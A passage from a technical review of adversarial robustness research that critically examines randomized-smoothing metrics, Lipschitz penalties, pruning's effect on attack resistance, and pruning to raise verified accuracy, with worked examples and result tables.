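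They suggest publishing the whole distribution of $p$, measured once with many copies, for users who can't run 100,000 copies themselves. Anyone can then work out the expected certified accuracy for fewer copies without running the network again. For example, with $\sigma=1$, 100 copies and 99% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a $p$ of at least 0.81. Their own CIFAR-10 network reaches this on 31.6% of the test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

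They would call one network better than another only if the first has a larger share of images above every threshold for $p$ from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs of networks cannot be ranked by this standard. At $\sigma=0.25$ their recipe beats CAT-RS, but at $\sigma=0.5$ it has the highest ACR and is still the worst of all the methods tested at thresholds below 0.75. The standard removes the bias towards easy images, but it is still a measure of certificates, not of resistance to attack.

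Sun and colleagues accept that earlier methods made real progress at large radii, and their own recipe proved useful there too. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reuses the network from that recipe as a specialist for large radii, in a system that chooses a noise level $\sigma$ for each image. One smoothed network picks $\sigma$, and a second classifies the image with that amount of noise. The certified radius is the smaller of the distance within which the choice of $\sigma$ provably stays the same and the distance within which the class does.

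They report the results at each radius separately. With a single classifier adapted to the system, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method that varies the noise. At radius 0, the new system's accuracy was lower than the earlier method's, at 70.5% compared with 76.5%, a loss that a single average could have hidden.

Other researchers have only partly followed the advice. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) compares methods by certified accuracy at preset radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports certified accuracies but also claims a state-of-the-art ACR of 2.886 on MNIST. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ACR more narrowly, to estimate how much certified radius a system loses when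 it uses fewer noisy copies. That use is easier to defend because the base classifier stays the same, so a higher average can't come from training it to neglect hard images.

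## Pruning and regularising to lower a network's sensitivity

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, however sharply its output changes with its input. Another approach is to train or prune the network so that its output changes more slowly. In the bound behind the CLEVER score, the guaranteed distance is the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant. A smaller constant therefore gives a larger guaranteed distance, provided the margin doesn't shrink with it.

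### A penalty on the gradients

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived this bound and then turned it into a training penalty. Write $g_{ab}=f_a-f_b$ for the difference between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$. For $n$ training inputs $x_i$ and $K$ classes, their cross-Lipschitz penalty is

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla g_{ab}(x_i)\big\|_2^2\right).$$

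Each term is the squared slope of the difference between two class scores at one training image. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda\Omega$. The cross-entropy term pushes the correct class's score above the others, which enlarges the margin, and the penalty reduces the slope that an attacker can use to close it.

The bound requires the largest slope anywhere in a ball around the image, but the penalty uses only the slope at the image. A network can be flat at every training image and steep a short distance away. Goodfellow's staircase, for example, would have a penalty of zero. A lower penalty therefore doesn't prove robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko computed the guarantee separately after training, for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 smooth units.

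They also showed why the Lipschitz constant should be local. A good robust classifier is almost flat within each class and changes steeply at the borders, so its global constant is large even if no image is near a border. On average, the guarantees from global constants were only 13% to 69% as large as those from local ones. For MNIST, they were 69% as large without regularisation and 21% with the penalty, which suggests that the penalty flattened the network mainly around the images.

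They estimated how large a change an attacker needs by approximating the network with a linear function around each image, solving for the smallest change that would alter the prediction while keeping all pixels in the valid range, and searching for the exact decision boundary. They report that the penalty increased both the guaranteed distance and the distance this attack needed, with little or no loss of accuracy. Training did not use the attack, so the gain did transfer to it. But the attack starts from the gradient at the image, which the penalty shrinks, and a stronger attack might have found closer adversarial examples. The larger guaranteed distances are safer evidence because gradient masking cannot inflate them.

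This penalty comes closest to training on the quantity that CLEVER estimates. No published study appears to have trained or pruned a network to raise its CLEVER score and then attacked the result. Weng and colleagues only scored finished networks. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculated CLEVER scores for pruned networks as an extra check in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, but they did not prune to raise those scores.

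Computation is one obstacle to training a network directly on its CLEVER score. With the original settings, scoring all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once against nine wrong classes would take about $2.3\times10^{11}$ gradient computations. The resulting score might also be misleading, because an optimiser could raise it by flattening the network wherever the samples fall. Goodfellow showed that this kind of gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness.

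### Why sparser weights might help

Pruning is a less direct way to reduce the Lipschitz constant. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_j$, multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input gives

$$L_k \le \|w_c-w_k\|_q\prod_{j=1}^{d-1}\|W_j\|_p,$$

where $L_k$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin over class $k$, $d$ is the number of layers, and $w_c$ and $w_k$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, prove the bound in this form, and Guo and colleagues prove a slightly tighter one that also accounts for inactive units. Both groups argue that sparser weights lower the bound, that a lower bound keeps $L_k$ small, and that a small $L_k$ increases the guaranteed distance.

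Guo and colleagues try to make the link to sparsity precise. They suppose that pruning deletes each weight of layer $j$ at random with probability $\alpha_j$, and prove that the expected constant satisfies

$$\mathbb E[L_k]\le C\,\big(1-\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{d-1})\big),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on how much is pruned and $\eta$ grows with every $\alpha_j$.

This means little in practice, because the factor $\eta$ in their proof is a lower limit on the probability that pruning switches off the entire last hidden layer. When that happens, the network's output is constant around the input, so no small change can fool the network, but it is useless. If a layer of 100 units is fed by 300 others, half of them active, and 90% of the weights are deleted, the chance that all 15,000 active connections disappear is $0.9^{15000}$, or about $10^{-686}$. For a network of ordinary size, the theorem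 therefore guarantees practically no reduction. In their experiments, they also removed the smallest weights instead of random ones, and retrained the rest.

Wang and colleagues take their bound to mean that a network should be more robust if it has fewer non-zero weights, or if its weights are closer to zero. They get the first claim by setting $p=0$, which turns the norm into a count of non-zero weights. But they state the theorem only for $q=1$ and $q=2$, where $p$ is infinity or 2, so it supports only the second claim.

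### When a smaller bound doesn't help

The true constant can rise while an upper bound on it falls. Take a linear layer with the weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $W'$ is what remains after pruning one weight. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is a common upper bound on how far a layer can stretch its input. It falls from 2 to 1.73. The spectral norm, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of a linear layer for $\ell_2$ changes, rises from 1.41 to 1.62. The deleted weight had been partly cancelling the effect of the others.

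Cancellation between layers causes the same problem in any norm. If pruning deletes only one of two identical units that cancel each other, the output starts to depend on the remaining unit, even though the product of the layer norms has not increased.

The product bound also leaves a lot of room for such changes. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) describes an MNIST network that kept its test accuracy after losing 95% of its weights. For one of the network's outputs, it reports a product bound of 691.5, a tighter upper bound of 88.3 and a lower bound of 84.2, so the product bound was about eight times too high. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, similarly warn that products of the norms of pruned matrices can grow exponentially with dimension.

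Even a real fall in the Lipschitz constant may not improve robustness, because pruning also changes the margin. Suppose the margin is $2x_1+x_2$ and the input is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The margin is then 1.5, the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the nearest adversarial example is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.67. Deleting the smaller weight lowers the constant to 2 and the margin to 1.0, so the distance falls to 0.5. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance is 0.5 both before and after.

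Guo and colleagues observed a mild form of this in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 1s from 7s. After one round of removing a third of the weights and retraining, the average $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example fell from 2.010 to 2.001. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, however, sparser linear classifiers resisted attacks better. The attacks they used are the best possible against linear classifiers if pixel limits are ignored, so these results don't depend on attack quality.

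*REST* (2020), a method for compressing sleep-monitoring networks, takes the margin problem into account. It trains every layer towards a spectral norm of 1, because larger norms can amplify noise and smaller ones can make it harder to tell classes apart.

Retraining can also undo the reduction. According to *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), random pruning shrinks the spectral norm in wide, randomly initialised networks, and multiplying the surviving weights by $(1-s)^{-1/2}$ restores it, where $s$ is the share of weights removed. At 90% sparsity this factor is about 3.2. Ordinary retraining may also enlarge the surviving weights, since larger weights can increase margins and so lower the cross-entropy loss.

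### How pruned networks fared under attack

Guo and colleagues pruned two small networks for MNIST and two deeper ones for CIFAR-10, starting from ten trained copies of each. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained. They measured accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ limit using FGSM and a randomised version of it, and the average $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example using DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary.

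Resistance rose with sparsity under both kinds of attack, up to a point that varied between networks. It then fell sharply, sometimes before accuracy on unaltered images did. Guo and colleagues also tested two published networks that earlier work had compressed very heavily:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | none | 26.6% | 1.39 |
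| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | none | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The heavily pruned LeNet-300-100 looks more robust under one attack and less robust under the other, so testing it only with FGSM would have led to the wrong conclusion about its robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks.

The same rise and fall appeared when they made the units' outputs, rather than the weights, sparse. In LeNet-300-100, raising the share of inactive units feeding the last layer from 45% to 76% increased accuracy under FGSM from 28.6% to 39.9%. With 95% inactive, accuracy under FGSM dropped to 21.0%, although accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%.

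These networks had only ordinary training, and FGSM is a weak attack. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially with ten PGD steps, pruned them in a single round by four methods, trained them adversarially again, and attacked them with 100 PGD steps at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, only 4 of the 31 pruned networks kept more accuracy under attack than the network they came from, and the largest gain was half a percentage point. Results were better on Tiny ImageNet, where 14 of 19 improved. In the best case, removing 90% of a ResNet18's weights raised accuracy under attack from 14.4% to 17.3%. (ResNet18 is a common 18-layer design.)

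Wang and colleagues also pruned in several rounds, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values after each round, and then trained the final sparse network. On CIFAR-10, these were the accuracies under the 100-step attack:

| Weights removed | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| 30% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 45.6% |
| 80% | 48.2% | 45.2% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 45.2% |
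| 95% | 39.4% | 40.1% |

VGG16 gained up to 0.9 points and kept most of that gain up to 90% sparsity, while ResNet18 never matched its unpruned version. Both fell steeply at 95% sparsity. Pruning can therefore save memory while keeping most of a network's resistance, but these results are weak evidence that sparsity causes resistance.

Wang and colleagues also copied a pruned network's trained weights back into the full-size network, filled the gaps with starting values and trained it again. VGG16 reached 47.5% and ResNet18 50.3%, both better than with ordinary adversarial training. The new networks had more weights near zero, and Wang and colleagues credit that for the gain. But they also report that penalising a large network's weights to make them sparse did not work. If small weights were the cause, the penalty should have helped too, so the gain may come from the unusual training sequence.

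### What happened to the constant itself

The argument for pruning predicts that pruned networks have smaller Lipschitz constants. Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, estimated the constants of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and report that every pruning method except one raised them. They list figures for three methods, each with half the weights removed:

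| Network | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Unpruned | $7.27\times10^{18}$ |
| Edge-popup | $2.92\times10^{11}$ |
| CroPit | $6.62\times10^{27}$ |
| EarlyCroP | $8.95\times10^{20}$ |

CroPit and EarlyCroP choose which weights to prune by their effect on the gradients, before training or early in it. Edge-popup, the exception, never trains the weights and only learns which random starting values to keep. Its low figure may mean that training, which makes weights larger, affects the estimate more than the number of weights does.

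Estimates this large reveal almost nothing about how far an attacker must move a real image. With a constant of $7\times10^{18}$, even a margin of 10 would guarantee a distance of only about $10^{-18}$. The estimates describe the network's overall sensitivity, which can be enormous far from any image, so pruning may still have lowered the local constants.

They do show that a higher estimated constant can come with better resistance. Ayle and colleagues found that almost all of their eight pruning methods improved accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ FGSM. They found no such improvement under $\ell_2$ FGSM, whereas Guo and colleagues found gains in both norms. The two studies used different networks, pruning methods and attacks, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

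### The condition number at high sparsity

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, propose an explanation for why resistance collapses when pruning goes too far. A matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others. Its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest,

$$\kappa(W)=\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}.$$

If a linear layer turns $x$ into $y=Wx$, and a change $\delta x$ in the input causes a change $\delta y$ in the output, then

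$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|}\le\kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

When $\kappa$ is large, the useful part of an image may lie in a direction that the layer barely passes on, while an attacker's change lies in the direction it amplifies most. The two-by-two matrix $W$ above stretches every direction by 1.41, so its condition number is 1. After pruning, the stretch ranges from 0.62 to 1.62, and the condition number is 2.6. Heavy pruning can leave whole rows or columns of zeros, which can make the smallest stretch zero and the condition number infinite.

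This is a plausible account, because it considers the strength of the useful signal as well as the sensitivity. The theorem that Feng and colleagues offer in support is weaker than they suggest. It states that

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{L_k}{\|W\|}\le\kappa(W),$$

and they conclude that $\kappa$ must rise sharply as pruning shrinks $\|W\|$. But in the linear case that their proof uses, $L_k$ is never more than $2\|W\|$. The left-hand side therefore never exceeds 1, and a condition number is never below 1, so the inequality holds for every matrix and doesn't force $\kappa$ to rise. Nor does an infinite condition number make a layer more sensitive. Deleting the last weight in the bottom row of $W'$ gives an infinite $\kappa$, yet the largest stretch falls from 1.62 back to 1.41.

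Their method, TSCNC, estimates how much the adversarial loss would change without each weight, removes the weights that matter least, and trains the rest adversarially with the extra penalty

$$\mathcal L_{CC}=\sum_{l}\log\left(\tau+\|W_l\|_F^2\right),\qquad \tau=10^{-4}.$$

They call this a condition number constraint, although the penalty doesn't contain the condition number $\kappa$. Halving every weight lowers the penalty but leaves each condition number unchanged. The penalty directly keeps weights small, though their measurements also show lower condition numbers during training.

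Feng and colleagues compared TSCNC with HYDRA and MAD, two earlier methods that also choose weights by their effect on the adversarial loss. Accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network, weights removed | HYDRA | MAD | TSCNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 90% | 42.55% | 43.12% | 49.49% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 40.19% | 40.62% | 46.43% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 90% | 49.16% | 49.50% | 54.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 95% | 47.46% | 47.55% | 53.54% |

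The most informative test removed the penalty and kept everything else the same. For the WideResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 54.1% to 49.9% at 90% sparsity, and from 53.5% to 45.6% at 95%. At 95% sparsity, the penalty added 5 points of accuracy under PGD and 8 under AutoAttack. A gain that came from gradient masking would normally shrink under AutoAttack, the stronger of the two, so this is good evidence that keeping the weights small makes a heavily pruned network more resistant to attack, though it doesn't establish that the condition number is the reason.

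These comparisons also provide no evidence that pruning itself helps, because they include no unpruned network. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% without pruning to 72.8% at 90% sparsity. They don't explain why their main results give 57.6% for the same design at the same sparsity.

### A theorem for pruned policies

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, applied the argument to reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn rewards. The attacker can change each observation the policy receives by up to $\epsilon$, but can't change the real state of the world. The damage is the expected total reward $V$ without an attack minus the reward $\tilde V$ under the best possible attack. For the usual activation functions, they prove that in every state

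$$V-\tilde V\le \alpha c\,\tilde L\,\epsilon,\qquad \tilde L=\prod_{l}\min\left\{\|W_l\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_l\|_1\|W_l\|_\infty}\right\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ depends on the rewards and $c$ on how random the policy's actions are. The norms $\|W\|_1$ and $\|W\|_\infty$ are the largest column and row sums of absolute weights, respectively. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so it can't increase the bound.

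Pedley and colleagues conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust, but their theorem proves only that an upper limit on the damage doesn't rise. In the two-by-two example, $\tilde L$ falls from 2 to 1.73 while the true sensitivity rises. They acknowledge in an appendix that pruning may not lower a sharper bound based on the policy's sensitivity near each state. Training between pruning steps can also make the weights larger again.

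The limit is also extremely loose. With the paper's settings for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, $\alpha c\epsilon$ is about 5,900 times the largest reward the policy can get in one step. No attack can do more damage than 200 times that reward, so the theorem is informative only if $\tilde L$ is below about 0.03, which is very unlikely for a trained network.

The experiments used Hopper and two other simulated robots, with five training runs for each setting. On Hopper, removing 40% to 60% of the weights raised the reward by several hundred points under two of the attacks, MAD and Robust Sarsa. MAD changes the observation to alter the policy's choice of actions as much as possible. Robust Sarsa learns how good each action is and steers the policy towards bad ones. Gains were smaller and less consistent against value-guided attacks, which look for observations with a low predicted future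 reward. Pedley and colleagues suggest that pruning reduces sensitivity in general but leaves weaknesses to particular observations.

For each robot and pruning method, they then picked the sparsity that best balanced reward with and without attacks. At these sparsities, removing the smallest weights raised the average reward under attack by 23% to 26%. But choosing the sparsity after seeing the results favours pruning, and rewards varied widely between training runs. In 7 of the 12 combinations of robot and pruning method, the worst run's reward under attack was lower than the unpruned baseline's. It was only 53% of the baseline's for the two-legged Walker2d with the smallest weights removed.

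## Pruning networks to raise verified accuracy

The studies above pruned networks to save memory or to lower their sensitivity. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) pruned them to raise verified accuracy, their name for certified accuracy. Every adversarially trained network they pruned gained verified accuracy but lost accuracy under attack. The gains in verified accuracy are more convincing for networks trained with certified training, although they report no attacks on those networks.

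### Unstable units and branch-and-bound

Let $l$ and $u$ be a verifier's lower and upper bounds on the input of a ReLU over the allowed set of images. If $l\ge 0$, the unit always outputs its input unchanged, and if $u\le 0$, it always outputs zero. In both cases the unit is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If $l<0<u$, the unit is unstable. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes proving units stable as a primary way to make verification scale.

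Branch-and-bound verifiers first enclose the output of each unstable unit between two straight lines. The upper line is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

and the lower one passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. This gives a quick lower bound on the margin, but often one that is too low. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into one case where its input is positive and one where it is negative. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter, and the verifier can keep splitting unproved cases until its time runs out.

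Take the two-unit network used earlier to explain intervals, with a wider box and a different constant. The input is $(0.6,\,0.4)$, $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and the margin is

$$m=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-0.35.$$

The first unit's input lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so it is stable. The second unit's input lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so it is unstable, and the upper line limits its output to $0.75(x_1-x_2)+0.15$. The margin is then at least $0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.5$. This bound can be as low as −0.05, so the verifier has to split the second unit into two cases. Where $x_1\ge x_2$, the margin is $2x_2-0.35$, which is at least 0.05. Where $x_1\le x_2$, it is $x_1+x_2-0.35$, which is at least 0.25. The margin is positive in both cases, so the input is robust.

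Deleting the second unit makes the split unnecessary. The margin becomes $x_1+x_2-0.35$, which is at least 0.25 everywhere in the box. But the deletion also changes how the input $(0.9,\,0.1)$ is classified, because the margin there rises from −0.15 to 0.65. If that input belongs to the other class, the pruned network misclassifies it.

### How pruning helps the verifier

Li and colleagues expect pruning to help in several ways. In IBP, a layer turns the interval radii $r$ into $|W|r$, so setting a weight to zero can only narrow the next layer's intervals if the other weights stay the same. Narrower intervals should also cross zero less often, which leaves fewer units to split. Removing whole channels (groups of units in a convolutional layer that share one filter) shrinks the network, so computing each bound takes less time and memory.

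Pruning doesn't always reduce the number of unstable units, because deleting a weight also moves the centre of the interval. Suppose a unit receives $x_1+x_2-0.55$ and the input is $(0.6,\,0.4)$ with $\epsilon=0.1$. Its interval is [0.25, 0.65], so it is stable. Without the weight on $x_2$, the interval is [−0.05, 0.15], which is half as wide but crosses zero, so the unit becomes unstable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Linearity Grafting* that sparse weights don't necessarily make units stable, especially in convolutional networks.

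Li and colleagues therefore also trained some networks with a penalty on instability. It builds on the RS Loss of Xiao and colleagues, which for each ReLU is

$$-\tanh(1+l\,u).$$

The product $lu$ is positive for a stable unit and negative for an unstable one. In the networks Li and colleagues used, a batch normalisation layer before each ReLU rescales every channel by a learned factor $\gamma$. Training can then lower the penalty on an unstable unit by shrinking $\gamma$, which pulls both limits towards zero without making the unit stable. Their normalised version, NRSLoss, is

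$$-\tanh\left(1+\frac{l\,u}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

and they block its gradient from changing $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, a unit with the interval [−2, 2] gets a penalty of 0.995 and one with the interval [1, 3] gets −0.999. With $\gamma=2$, the interval [−2, 2] gets a penalty of 0. NRSLoss is therefore gentler on channels with a large $\gamma$, which Li and colleagues regard as the important ones.

NRSLoss is lower when the intervals of a network's units stay on one side of zero or barely cross it. The formula doesn't use the correct class or any attack. During adversarial training, the interval limits $l$ and $u$ come from IBP, so the penalty, like an IBP loss, can fall just because the network has become easier to bound.

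### The experiment

Li and colleagues used a seven-layer network with 6.7 million weights, the largest for which complete verification fitted in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at a perturbation size of 2/255, and on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at 0.1. They verified it with Beta-CROWN, a branch-and-bound program, allowing 300 seconds per image. To save time, they verified only the first 200 test images of each dataset.

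They compared nine pruning methods. Most remove individual weights from the convolutional layers, taking 20% of those remaining in each of 16 rounds. After each round, the surviving weights go back to their starting values and training begins again. Two methods remove whole channels. One of these, Network Slimming, penalises the factors $\gamma$ during training and deletes the channels where $\gamma$ is smallest.

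One group of networks was trained adversarially with FGSM and GradAlign, a regularization term that keeps the gradients around an image aligned and is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The other group had certified training with CROWN-IBP. The "FGSM" column in the results table refers to the training method. Li and colleagues never name the attack used to measure the adversarial accuracies in that column.

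In the version published in 2023, Li and colleagues name PGD as the attack in one additional experiment, on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They report that the unpruned network has a clean accuracy of 83.8%, an accuracy under PGD of 81.7% and a verified accuracy of 91.3%. These figures must be wrong, because no network can be provably right on more images than it classifies correctly. If they were error rates instead, the attack would be making the network more accurate. The experiment is therefore no evidence either way.

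### The gain after adversarial training

The table compares each unpruned network with the pruned network that had the highest verified accuracy on the same dataset. For CIFAR-10 it also includes plain magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

| Data | Network | Clean | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Unpruned | 85.2% | 81.2% | 1.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Magnitude pruning with NRSLoss | 81.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |
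| SVHN | Unpruned | 94.8% | 89.2% | 2.0% |
| SVHN | HYDRA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Magnitude pruning | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network Slimming | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |

On CIFAR-10, Network Slimming kept 35% of the channels and raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 26.0%. Accuracy under attack fell by 19 points and clean accuracy by 25.5. Verified accuracy rose and accuracy under attack fell in all 27 combinations of dataset and pruning method.

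By the two-sided limit, the unpruned CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy is between 1.5% and 68.6%, and the slimmed network's is between 26.0% and 49.6%. Pruning could therefore have raised true robust accuracy by as much as 48 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 43. The slimmed network does have a much higher guaranteed minimum, which matters to someone who needs a proof for each image.

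Pruning is much more likely to have reduced the network's true robustness than to have increased it. For an increase, the attack must have missed at least 19 percentage points more fragile images on the unpruned network than on the pruned one. Attacks can miss many fragile images. Xiao and colleagues' verifier found counterexamples that a 40-step PGD attack had missed on at least 2% of images for one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and on at least 10% for one MNIST network at 0.3. But a 19-point gap between two networks would be extraordinary at a radius as small as 2/255. The figure of 68.6% is also plausible, since the adversarially trained seven-layer networks in CTBench kept 72.4% under AutoAttack at the same radius.

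Verification times also suggest that most of the gain came from easier proofs. Beta-CROWN spent an average of 279 of the 300 seconds allowed per image on the unpruned network and 73 on the slimmed one. It evidently ran out of time on most images before pruning, so the 1.5% verified accuracy is weak evidence of how robust the unpruned network was.

Pruning did make the network's correct classifications less sensitive to the attack. The attack caused errors on 17% of the images that the unpruned network had classified correctly, compared with 13% for the pruned network. But the pruned network was so much less accurate without the attack that it also classified fewer images correctly under attack.

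Li and colleagues explain the loss as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness. They found fewer unstable units in sparser networks, and argue that a network with only stable units would be a linear function, too simple to classify well. This overstates the problem, because stability is defined around one image at a time. A unit can be on around every cat image and off around every ship image, so a network can be linear near each image without being linear overall. Still, every stable unit removes a bend near some image, and the two-unit example shows how removing a bend can make a correct answer wrong.

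The penalty itself made the trade-off slightly worse. Adding NRSLoss to magnitude pruning raised verified accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the three datasets, but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4 points on FashionMNIST and up to 4.4 points on CIFAR-10. Stability alone does not reliably predict verified accuracy. The older RS Loss made the units more stable than NRSLoss did, but gave lower verified accuracy on all three datasets.

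### The gain after certified training

With certified training, pruning improved both clean and verified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, magnitude pruning with NRSLoss raised verified accuracy from 43.0% to 51.2% and clean accuracy from 54.1% to 62.2%, averaged over five random seeds. The pruning kept 21% of the convolutional weights.

No allowed attack can push the pruned networks' accuracy below 51.2% on the tested images, while the guarantee for the unpruned networks was only 43.0%. The pruned networks' guarantee is also stronger than the slimmed network's 26.0%, and it comes with better clean accuracy. The unpruned networks classified only 54.1% of images correctly, so their robust accuracy could be at most 11.1 points higher than their guarantee. To match the pruned networks, they would have to be robust on at least 8.2 of those points.

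Li and colleagues do not report these networks' accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy is therefore the only upper limit on true robust accuracy, which may have changed by anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 19.2. If an attack had reduced the unpruned networks' accuracy below 51.2% on the same images, it would have proved that pruning made the networks more robust.

The verification times suggest that pruning did raise true robust accuracy. Beta-CROWN averaged 6.7 seconds per image on the unpruned networks. If that average counts each time-out as 300 seconds, at most 2.2% of the images timed out. If every other run ended in a proof or a counterexample, true robust accuracy was at most 45.2% before pruning. On the same assumptions, it was between 51.2% and 53.2% afterwards, a gain of 6 to 10 points. But Li and colleagues don't report how many runs timed out or found a counterexample,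 so this is only an inference.

Pruning may help because certified training has to keep the intervals narrow, and a network with fewer weights can do this while constraining the remaining weights less. Pruning also raised verified accuracy from 43.5% to 54.0% with another certified training method, and from 42.4% to 49.6% with a narrow 18-layer network. The gain was much smaller at 8/255, where the best pruning method raised verified accuracy from 29.3% to 31.5% and the other eight changed it by between −1.3 and +1.0 points.

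The unpruned networks were a weak baseline. In CTBench, a different seven-layer network reached 56.0% certified accuracy at 2/255 with plain IBP training and no pruning. Some of the 8 points may therefore compensate for poor initial training, and pruning might add less to a well-trained network.

### Small samples and the choice of sparsity

The slimmed network's 26.0% is 52 of the 200 images tested, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 33% for new images. This is enough to establish a large rise from 1.5%, but not to rank Network Slimming above magnitude pruning, whose network was verified on only five fewer images. Li and colleagues report that results on 200 and 1,000 images didn't differ on average, but that doesn't show whether a gap of a few points between methods is real. The adversarially trained results also come from a single training run per method.

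The clean accuracy of 82.4% and the accuracy under attack of 68.6% can't come from 200 images, because they are not multiples of half a point. They were apparently measured on a larger set, so the two limits don't refer to exactly the same images. Such mismatches can matter when differences are small. For one pruned network, Li and colleagues report 47.5% verified accuracy with IBP and 46.3% with Beta-CROWN. They correctly expect Beta-CROWN to be the tighter verifier, so its lower score is probably due to different test images.

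They also verified the network from every pruning round on these 200 images and reported the one with the highest verified accuracy, which favours pruning. For certified training, they averaged over five seeds before choosing a round, which reduces this bias. Choosing the best round separately for each seed would have raised the 51.2% to 51.8%, and the result with RS Loss from 46.3% to 48.6%.

After adversarial training, choosing by verified accuracy selected the sparsest network, with only 3% of its weights left, for every method that removes individual weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, resistance to PGD had already dropped steeply with 5% of the weights left. A developer choosing by accuracy under attack would probably have stopped pruning much earlier and kept a network with lower verified accuracy but more resistance to attack.

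### Easier proofs with unchanged resistance

Xiao and colleagues had already reported a large rise in verified accuracy with almost no change in resistance. They trained MNIST networks adversarially at 0.1 and added one measure after another to make verification easier:

| Training | Unstable units per image | Under PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 95.04% | 19.00% |
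| Plus a penalty on the size of weights | 505 | 95.25% | 82.17% |
| Plus deleting weights below 0.001 | 503 | 95.38% | 89.13% |
| Plus removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| Plus RS Loss | 101 | 95.13% | 94.33% |

The first network was verified on 100 images with an hour per image, and the others on all 10,000 with two minutes per image. Verified accuracy rose by 75 points, while accuracy under PGD varied by no more than 0.4 points.

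The verifier's counterexamples show that true robust accuracy was at most 94.45% before the last step, RS Loss, and at most 94.38% after it. RS Loss therefore changed true robust accuracy by between −0.12 and +2.80 points, and the flat PGD results suggest that the change was close to zero.

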